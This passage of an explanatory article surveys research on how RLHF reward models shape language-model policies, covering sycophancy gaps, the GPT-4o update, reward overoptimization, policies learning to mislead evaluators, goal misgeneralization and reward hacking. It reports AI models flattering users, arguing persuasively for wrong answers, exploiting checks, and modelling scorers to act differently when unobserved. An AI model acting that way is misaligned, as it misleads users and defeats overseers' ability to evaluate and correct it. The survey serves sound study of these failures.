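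The theory also suggests subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. This can hold agreement at its starting level, and the smallest penalty that does so is (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀). In the window example, this is exactly 0.5, the size of the gap. In the example with rare persuasive answers, it is about 1.1 at β = 1, even though agreeing answers score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy stays as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce, but they did not train a model this way. The penalty also requires a program that can recognize agreement, and the policy might learn to agree in ways the program misses, such as selective framing.

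### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions to which they added a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model generate 128 answers, telling it to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

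All three reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but each gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of them. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The two instructions may have produced answers that differed in warmth or length as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap could reflect style. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one of the three prompts they show as random examples, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves no false belief to correct. All three reward models are small, and developers now have stronger ones.

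They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with only supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. The theorem nearly guarantees this direction, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the experiment also shows that a gap measured on answers written to specification carries over to answers another model gives naturally.

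A version of the same Llama model trained with proximal policy optimization was also more sycophantic than the starting version. This was an existing public model, so the comparison is weaker evidence that gaps in the three tested reward models caused the increase.

An overall sycophancy rate can hide large changes in both directions. Suppose a reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than disagreement on 35% of prompts and 0.5 lower on the other 65%, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time on every prompt. At β = 4, agreement rises to 76% on the first set of prompts and falls to 5% on the rest, but the average remains 30%. A developer tracking only the average would see no effect, even though the model now usually confirms certain misconceptions.

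### A planted preference that came through weakly

In an experiment at Google, reinforcement learning appeared to weaken a reward model's preference. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) looked for a way to detect whether a company trains on documents that users upload. They put a marker in some documents and added an instruction to insert a meaningless string in the answer when the marker was present. Feedback slightly favoured answers that followed the instruction. They altered 1% of the examples, trained a reward model and then a policy, and checked on new documents whether the marker made the string more probable.

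The reward model had learned the association well. It scored outputs containing the string higher when the document had the marker than when it did not, by 0.48 on question answering and 0.53 on meeting summaries. In the policies, the marker raised the log probability of the string by only about 0.08 and 0.12 respectively, making the string 8% and 13% more likely. Chen and colleagues divide these increases in log probability by the increases in reward score, report that 17% to 23% of the signal reached the policy, and call reinforcement learning a "lossy transmission process".

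The percentage is hard to interpret because a reward gap and a gap in log probability have different units. In the ideal policy, training changes the log odds between two answers to a prompt by β times their reward gap, so the ratio between the two gaps is β. An ideal policy with β = 0.17 would have a ratio of 0.17 with no loss. If the developer doubled every score and halved β, the ideal policy would stay the same but the ratio would halve.

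However, the policies changed much less than the ideal formula predicts for the training settings. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.01 for proximal policy optimization and 0.04 for GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt. Taken at face value, these coefficients correspond to β = 100 and β = 25. Even at β = 25, a gap of 0.48 would raise the log odds by 12, which multiplies the odds by more than 160,000. This comparison is rough because GRPO normally rescales rewards within each group of answers, but rescaling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

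A more likely reason is that training stopped long before the policy approached the ideal. It made a single pass through the data, and only one example in a hundred carried the planted preference. When Chen and colleagues altered 0.5% of examples, the effect was weaker, and at 0.1% it nearly disappeared. The policy also learns only from answers it writes. As the researchers point out, if the starting model almost never produces the string, training has no chance to reinforce it. The ideal formula avoids this problem because it reweights every possible answer at once.

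The experiment also compares different prompts, because adding the marker to a document changes the prompt. So the arbitrary constant that a reward model adds for each prompt does not cancel in the reward gap, and Z does not cancel in the policy. Policies trained without planted examples showed a difference of about zero, which is some evidence that the marker had no effect of its own.

The results are therefore compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues. If training raised the log odds of answer B by 0.08, its share would go from 30% to 32%. Agreement would become more common, which Shapira and colleagues would call amplification. But the increase would be only 16% of a reward gap of 0.5, which Chen and colleagues would call attenuation. Researchers could test whether training weakens some preferences more than others by comparing the same answers to the same prompts before and after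 training, and calculating this ratio for several features. A feature with a much lower ratio than the rest would have lost influence during training.

### Editing the reward model and retraining the policy

*BiasReducer* gives more direct evidence that a reward model's preferences shape the policy, because it includes an experiment that changes only the reward model. The method adjusts just the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score, to make the score depend less on features such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

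The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral that strongly favored longer, more heavily formatted answers. On pairs where a voter had rejected the longer and more heavily formatted answer, it scored the voter's choice higher only 20% of the time before it was edited and 56% afterwards. The researchers then trained two small policies with GRPO, once with the original reward model and once with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, judged the policies' answers.

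| Policy | Reward model used in training | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
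| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training with the original reward model made both policies wordier and more sycophantic, while training with the edited one left both less sycophantic than before training. Qwen3-4B's answers grew by 57 words with the original reward model and by 11 with the edited one. Only the reward model's last layer differed between the two kinds of run, so the reward model's preferences evidently caused much of the change.

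The edit did not reduce quality. Qwen3-4B improved more with the edited reward model than with the original, and Llama-3.2-3B improved equally with both. The extra words that the original reward model encouraged apparently did little to improve the judge's ratings.

The evidence is weaker for sycophancy than for length. The sycophancy scores are all low, so differences of a few hundredths could partly be chance, and the table has no margins of error. A language model's judgment of sycophancy may also differ from a person's. The edit combined corrections for several features, so the drop in sycophancy may not have come from the correction aimed at it. An edit would probably change less if the reward model had a weaker bias towards style.

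### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an update making a deployed model more sycophantic involved GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

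In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, in a second post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI added that the changes had reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

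OpenAI had also tried to make better use of memory and fresher data in the update, and it said that these changes and the user feedback could have been partly responsible for the sycophancy, according to the news report *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. OpenAI named the thumbs ratings and the weakened primary signal as causes, but it did not say how much each change contributed.

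A small example shows how adding a second reward could have this effect. The numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own. Suppose the primary reward model scores agreement with a false belief 0.5 lower than correction, and the thumbs ratings score it 1.5 higher. At β = 4, training on the primary reward alone reduces the policy's agreement from 30% to 5%. If the developer instead gives the primary reward 70% of the weight and the ratings 30%, the combined gap is +0.1 and agreement rises from 30% to 39%.

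The claim that users gave a thumbs-up to agreement for its own sake is an inference. It is plausible, since ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest lean toward agreement in that situation. But establishing it would require the ratings or a version of the model trained without them. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, took OpenAI's second post to mean that the company had never before used thumbs data as an additional reward. That is also uncertain, since OpenAI described thumbs ratings in its first post as one of the signals it uses to teach its models.

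OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the standard evaluations missed the problem, but some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because users responded well to the new version in A/B tests, which gave it to some users and the old version to others. If the update had taught the model to win users' approval, a test that measured their approval would have made it look like an improvement.

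## What happens when the policy leaves the reward model's training data

A reward model learns from answers that earlier models wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones raters compared, which researchers call distribution shift. The reward model still scores these answers, but fewer of its training labels are relevant to those scores.

Training favours whatever scores highly, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The highest-scoring answers therefore include a disproportionate share of overrated ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0. The expected quality of an answer with score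 s is then

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4. The score is higher than the expected quality, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so errors of this kind can't make a policy worse as its score rises.

A reward model's errors can draw the policy toward unfamiliar answers if the errors are larger on those answers. Suppose 1% of the answers a policy could write are of a kind the raters never compared. These answers are no better or worse than the rest on average, but the reward model's errors in scoring them have a standard deviation of 2.

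| Score | Share of answers with this score that are unfamiliar | Their average quality, both kinds together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 7% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 38% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.3 |

The errors on unfamiliar answers are negative as often as positive, but selecting for high scores favors answers with positive errors. Raising the score from 4 to 5 lowers average quality by about 1. This is overoptimization. It happens in this example because the scores are less certain for some answers than for others, even though the reward model is unbiased.

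### Prediction error and rater error

A high score can be wrong because the reward model no longer predicts what raters would choose, or because it predicts them correctly and they are mistaken. If we put the raters' judgment on the same scale as the score, the two errors add up:

score − quality = (score − raters' judgment) + (raters' judgment − quality)

The first bracket is prediction error and the second is rater error. Fresh labels on the policy's new answers reduce only prediction error.

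Suppose the policy produces an answer to the church window question that repeats "as physicists agree" in every sentence, and the reward model scores it 2 above the true answer. If only one rater in ten would choose it over the true answer, the correct score difference is −2.2. A few hundred new comparisons would lower its score, and the policy would stop producing it. But new comparisons between the true answer and answer B, which seven in ten raters choose, would confirm B's lead of 0.85. If the policy had meanwhile started producing a more persuasive version of B that nine in ten raters choose, the new labels would raise the lead to 2.2.

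*Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF shows an extreme case of prediction error, an overoptimized model that wrote "Javascript" over and over, which no rater would approve of. The lecture also describes how Anthropic checked for overoptimization. The company split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy with both. If the score from the reward model used in training keeps rising while the other score stalls, the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to the reward model it was trained against. But this check can't reveal rater error present in both halves of the data, and it can miss prediction errors that the two reward models share.

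Lambert calls overoptimization a measurement problem rather than a generalization problem. That describes rater error well, but prediction error on unfamiliar answers is a failure to generalize by the reward model rather than the policy.

### The frozen reward model in Atari games

Early work on video games showed the value of collecting new labels during training. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without giving them the game score. Instead, the agents' reward came from a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. On the full schedule, 500 comparisons came before training and 6,300 during it. Each new batch used clips from the agent's latest play, so the labels kept up with changes in its behavior.

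The researchers found persistent reward hacking, in which the agent collects predicted reward without playing well, only when they froze the preference feedback. In most of their experiments, a program that knew the real game score supplied the labels. Such labels contain no systematic rater error, so the likely cause was prediction error, which continued labelling can correct. The experiments provide little evidence about what continued labelling would do when the labels are wrong.

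### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the language model against a proxy and tracked its score under the gold-standard model.

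Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be constants that depend on the proxy. The gain in gold score was close to

- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N
- d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon the gains run out. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

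For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so we can convert a distance d into a number of samples N. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Best-of-N can go past the peak, but the compute needed for sampling limits how far. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

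The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that, more data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve quality at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

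The main caveat is that the 6-billion-parameter reward model defined quality in these experiments, so the "rater" was never wrong and the curves measure only prediction error. Human raters can be wrong, so their approval and true quality could peak at different distances.

This pattern can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. The study used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

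### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality cannot exceed

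σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The term in K limits how strongly a policy can favour good answers when it stays near its starting point. The term in M limits how many good answers the labels can identify. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of n normal draws is typically no more than about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The limit from M applies no matter how the developer fits the reward model.

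The benefit of more labels therefore grows very slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log(pM). For best-of-N, that means sampling about ten times as many answers when there are ten times as many comparisons.

They tested the formula with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. Each of 128 new prompts had 8,192 candidate answers. As they increased M, the number of training comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But plain log M explained 99.0%, so both formulas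 fit that proxy's results about equally well. For the larger proxies, the square root formula fit better. When they added noise by changing about a third of the labels, the peak score still grew slowly, but the fit was looser.

These results support the idea that a developer can optimize further with more labels, but they do not show how far is safe in practice. The formula gives an upper limit and does not explain why quality falls past the peak. The same language model wrote both the training answers and the test answers, so the shift came only from selecting among its answers. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

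### When the policy gets better at convincing people

The experiments with a gold reward model cannot detect rater error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for it by having people judge answers whose correctness the researchers already knew.

The experiments used two tasks. In QuALITY, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark. The researchers trained policies with 7 billion parameters using proximal policy optimization. For QuALITY, they tried one reward model trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, they had too little human data to train a reward model. They had noticed that people mostly checked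 programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

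| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers became more convincing. On QuALITY, the trained policy invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for its choice. On APPS, its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

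New labels from these evaluators would have made the problem worse. When the policy was trained with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the evaluators accepted seven in ten of the wrong answers in the last column, so a reward model updated on their judgments would learn to score most of those answers highly. When the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, more than half of all their judgments were wrong.

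The researchers also trained policies with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. This suggests that the cause was the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The dispute over that experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the QuALITY reward models never received the passage. Their input was only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The code also cut the policy's copy of the passage so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions had become impossible to answer from the remaining text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy chose the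 same letter for about 98% of its answers.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they used the newer model without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

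The original team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real raters often lack the time to check a long document. This reply has some merit, since raters who see only part of what happened also end up rewarding a policy for hiding its failures in the mathematical model of Lang and colleagues, described earlier. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the missing passages, and a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to withhold the text that contains them.

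The human results remain valid as measurements despite the critique. The evaluators had the passage, and the trained policy still misled them more often. But the critique undermines the inference that ordinary RLHF would have a similar effect. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or the runs with the task-specific reward model. For APPS, they found that the code cut off about a third of the prompts, but they did not rerun the training. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

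Without new human evaluations, we don't know whether the policy that reached 72% accuracy also became more convincing when it was wrong. Even if it did, it could have misled people less often overall. If evaluators accepted 47% of its wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original study, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen from 24% to 20%, because fewer answers were wrong.

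### Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on test pairs. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. For each pairing, they compared the gain from optimizing against the proxy with the gain from optimizing directly against the gold model.

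More accurate proxies generally gave better policies, with a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for proximal policy optimization. But proxies with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results. One reason is that accuracy weights every pair equally, even though overrating a rare bad answer does far more harm than confusing two mediocre ones.

Which test pairs best predict the outcome depends on how hard the developer optimizes. For best-of-N, accuracy on pairs comparing a middling answer with a poor one was the best predictor. For reinforcement learning, pairs comparing a top answer with a middling one were more informative, presumably because the policy soon stops writing poor answers. Testing the reward models on answers from the policy's starting model did not consistently improve the predictions. Those answers may differ greatly from the ones the policy writes after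 training.

The study reversed labels at random, which makes reward models noisy but does not give them a shared bias, and it again used another reward model in place of people. It therefore shows that accuracy is an incomplete guide even when raters make no systematic errors.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

A reward model could rank every answer correctly and still be a poor training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, which means that the scores of the policy's own answers lie close to their average. Accuracy doesn't measure this spread because it depends only on the order of the scores.

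To see why the gaps matter, consider a policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer that makes the answer more or less likely. Raising the number for answer y changes the average score at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and r(y) is its score. Suppose the policy gives two answers equally often. If they score 0.5 and −0.5, the rate for the better answer is 0.25. If they score 0.01 and −0.01, it is 0.005. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the second gives a signal 50 times weaker.

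Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for language models in general. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger. The same bound applies to the time needed to raise true quality. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

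They also prove, for the simpler kind of policy with one number per answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. Suppose, for example, that a reward model scores the best of 100 answers far above the rest but reverses the order of the other 99. It ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%, yet it pushes the policy firmly towards the best answer.

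Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix the example with two answers, and developers commonly put reward models on a standard scale. But a reward model can give widely different scores to other models' answers and nearly identical scores to this policy's answers, and a common scale doesn't change that. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another. A benchmark built from other models' answers would not reveal this problem.

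Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the theory. In some cases, a policy trained on a proxy did better than one trained on the true reward, because the proxy gave the answers more widely spread scores. But high variance in the scores also moves the policy faster towards answers that the reward model overrates. Small gaps between scores don't affect best-of-N, which uses only their order, so the best reward model for choosing among finished answers may not be the best one for training.

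## Why a policy can generalize differently from the reward model that trained it

A reward model can score an answer to any prompt, but reinforcement learning uses its scores only on the training prompts. If the reward model would score true answers above answers that agree with the user on questions about tax law, but no training prompt concerns tax law, those scores have no direct effect on the policy. This would be true even if the reward model never made a mistake on unfamiliar answers.

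The argument has three premises:

1. Training uses the reward model only to score answers that the policy writes to training prompts.
2. Many policies would score equally well on those prompts and behave differently on others.
3. Which of these policies training produces depends on the starting model, the order of training and chance.

If all three hold, the policy's behaviour on new prompts need not match what the reward model would have scored highly there.

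Suppose two reward models give identical scores on every training prompt but rank answers in opposite orders on all other prompts. If a developer trains one policy with each, using the same starting model and the same random numbers, every update is identical, and so are the final policies. On a new prompt, the resulting policy can agree with at most one of the two reward models.

The formula for the ideal policy also doesn't determine how the trained policy will behave on a new prompt, because applying the formula there requires the reward model's scores on that prompt, which training never used. Training also calculates the KL penalty only on training prompts, so nothing directly keeps the policy close to its starting model on other prompts.

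Real reward models don't reverse their rankings of answers outside the training prompts. A developer often builds the policy and the reward model from related language models, so the two may extend a pattern in similar ways. But the reward model learns to score answers and the policy learns to write them, and the easiest way to do each may differ.

### Three policies with the same training reward

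Suppose a reward model tracks quality, and in every training prompt a user states a belief about physics that happens to be right. At least three kinds of policy would earn the same reward:

- A policy that checks users' claims about physics, where training scored its answers, and goes along with users on other subjects.
- A policy that agrees with users about everything.
- A policy that works out which answer will score highest and gives that one.

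The church window question comes up only after training. Answer A corrects the user's belief that glass flows, and answer B agrees with it.

| Prompt | Checks claims about physics | Agrees with users | Works out what will score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt, user right about physics | True answer | True answer | True answer |
| User wrong about window glass | A | B | A if it expects an informed scorer, B if it expects a typical crowd rater |
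| User wrong about tax law | Agrees | Agrees | Depends on what it expects the scorer to know |

A policy that told the truth about everything would receive the same training reward as these three policies, so we can't use the scores to predict such a policy or rule it out.

Training prompts from mistaken users would make the policies' average scores differ, but only slightly if such users are rare. If 1% of prompts contain a false belief and A scores 0.5 above B, the agreeing policy scores 0.005 lower on average than a truthful one. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 40,000 answers has a standard error of 0.005 too. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the policy can still learn from those few cases. But it might learn a narrow exception, such as correcting users about glass and agreeing with them about everything else.

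The policy that works out what will score highest is the hardest to recognise, because it can give the same answers as an honest one whenever it expects the scorer to be informed. One test is to ask the same question while changing what the policy believes about the scorer. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a version that pleases its overseers now so it can accomplish something else later. Such a policy might behave quite differently once it believed that nobody was scoring it.

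### Whether trained policies aim at reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that we should not expect reinforcement learning to produce a reward optimizer by default. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

His argument starts from what the score does during training. In the simplest algorithm of the relevant kind, an answer y to a prompt x changes the network's weights in proportion to

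(r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where r is the score and b is a baseline such as the average score. The second factor is the direction that makes this answer more probable, and the first sets how far to move and whether to move forwards or back. The score is only a multiplier in this update. The policy need not represent it, let alone value it, to become better at earning it.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no obvious reason to press it. By then it aims to clear rubbish, and pressing the button could change its goals so that it stopped doing so.

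Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward does not specifically select those that seek reward, because it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care above all about having as many descendants as possible.

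Critics dispute how widely this applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some systems plan explicitly by searching for actions with high predicted reward, so it seems natural to call reward their target. Turner's essay concerns simpler methods, including proximal policy optimization. Even these methods could train a network that learns and plans internally, and that planning might aim at reward.

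Language models raise another difficulty, which Turner left open in the essay. The robot learns to clear rubbish before it knows anything about reward, whereas a language model has read about reward, raters and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. It could therefore reason about the scorer from the start, and training could strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce one spontaneously.

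In Turner's view, a reward model that tracks quality strengthens whatever led the policy to good answers. A policy that reached them by checking facts should keep checking facts, but one that reached them by agreeing with users who happened to be right may keep agreeing when users are wrong. His doubts about reward optimizers apply to the policy that works out what will score highest, so the other two policies in the table remain quite possible.

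### Policies that model how they are rated

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, expected a policy to gain more from modelling the scorer. Her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* imagined a capable model trained with human feedback on many kinds of task. She expected such a model to come to understand its own situation, including how people rate it. Whenever raters were wrong, a policy that gave them what they would reward would score higher than an honest one. She called this strategy "playing the training game".

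In the window example, if the reward model has learned the raters' preference for B, it scores B 0.85 above A. If 2% of training prompts involve similar myths, a policy that always tells the truth earns 0.017 less reward per answer on average. This incentive is small but consistently in the same direction, and correcting the errors that developers notice leaves those they miss.

This incentive favours modelling the scorer over simpler habits only if the scorer makes many kinds of error. If the scorer's only error is to prefer agreement, a policy that simply agrees earns the same extra reward. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for capable models on many different tasks, where no short list of habits covers all the ways to impress a rater. In addition, the scorer in ordinary RLHF is the reward model, so a policy that modelled the raters accurately would lose reward where the reward model's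 preferences differ from people's, as they do for jargon.

If the reward model tracked quality accurately, a policy that models the scorer would receive the same reward as an honest one. Training would no longer favour the scorer-modelling policy, but could still produce it. The two policies could behave differently later, for example if an easily fooled person replaced the reward model.

### Goal misgeneralization

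Langosco and colleagues studied a related failure, called goal misgeneralization, in game-playing agents in 2022. In their best-known example, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end. It could still play the game, but it pursued the wrong goal. Later that year, Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond game-playing agents in a paper subtitled "Why correct specifications aren't enough for correct goals".

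Of the three positions, this one most clearly predicts that a policy may still fail in this way when its reward model tracks quality and scores every training answer correctly. The failure is possible if some other feature predicts those scores equally well. Whether the policy learns that feature depends on how varied the training prompts are and which pattern the network finds easier to learn. In the example of the agreeing policy, the feature is agreement with the user's opinion, which plays the same role as the end of the level.

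Experiments now show language models generalizing from their training in ways the training signal did not specify. In the experiments described here, that signal came from rules, software tests or constructed examples, not from a reward model fitted to raters' choices. These experiments are good tests of whether training determines behaviour in situations it did not cover, but they can't show how often ordinary RLHF goes wrong in this way.

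### Always choosing the first option

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026, *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*) trained language models on 1,266 school mathematics problems with four options each. The correct option always came first in one version of the training set, and its position varied in the other. A rule rewarded correct choices and proper formatting. The rule scored every answer correctly, but when the correct option always came first, choosing the first option earned the same reward as solving the problem.

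They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled, where guessing would give 25% accuracy. After training with varied positions, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right about 67% of the time and chose the first option 33% of the time. After training with the correct option first, it was right 26% of the time and chose the first option 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy was 82% with varied positions and 31% with the correct option first.

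Some models could still solve the problems. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B worked out that two drinks differed in price by $2, then chose the first option, which was 3. A language model judge found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of that model's answers, compared with 6% after training with varied positions. A stricter check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, found this pattern in 19% and 0%, respectively.

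The habit also spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology, logic and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the first option 77% of the time, up from 27%. In another test, the model had to choose between a violent career and honest work. It chose the violent career 84% of the time when that option came first and never when it came second, so it had learned to prefer the first position rather than violence.

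Mishra and colleagues next trained the affected models for 200 more steps with varied positions. Many improved on mathematics, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose the first option on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. This last stage used the same reward that had produced good models in the comparison runs, so what the policy had learned earlier evidently still affected its answers, though longer training might have removed the habit.

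The experiment directly supports the prediction from goal misgeneralization, but its shortcut predicted every label, which a feature of preference data rarely does. The training also began with a stage in which models answered with a letter and no reasoning, which may have made the habit easier to acquire.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found that a policy can learn something unwanted even when the test problems match the training problems, unlike those in the mathematics experiment. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. Passing every test required cheating, for instance by writing a special case for the wrong one.

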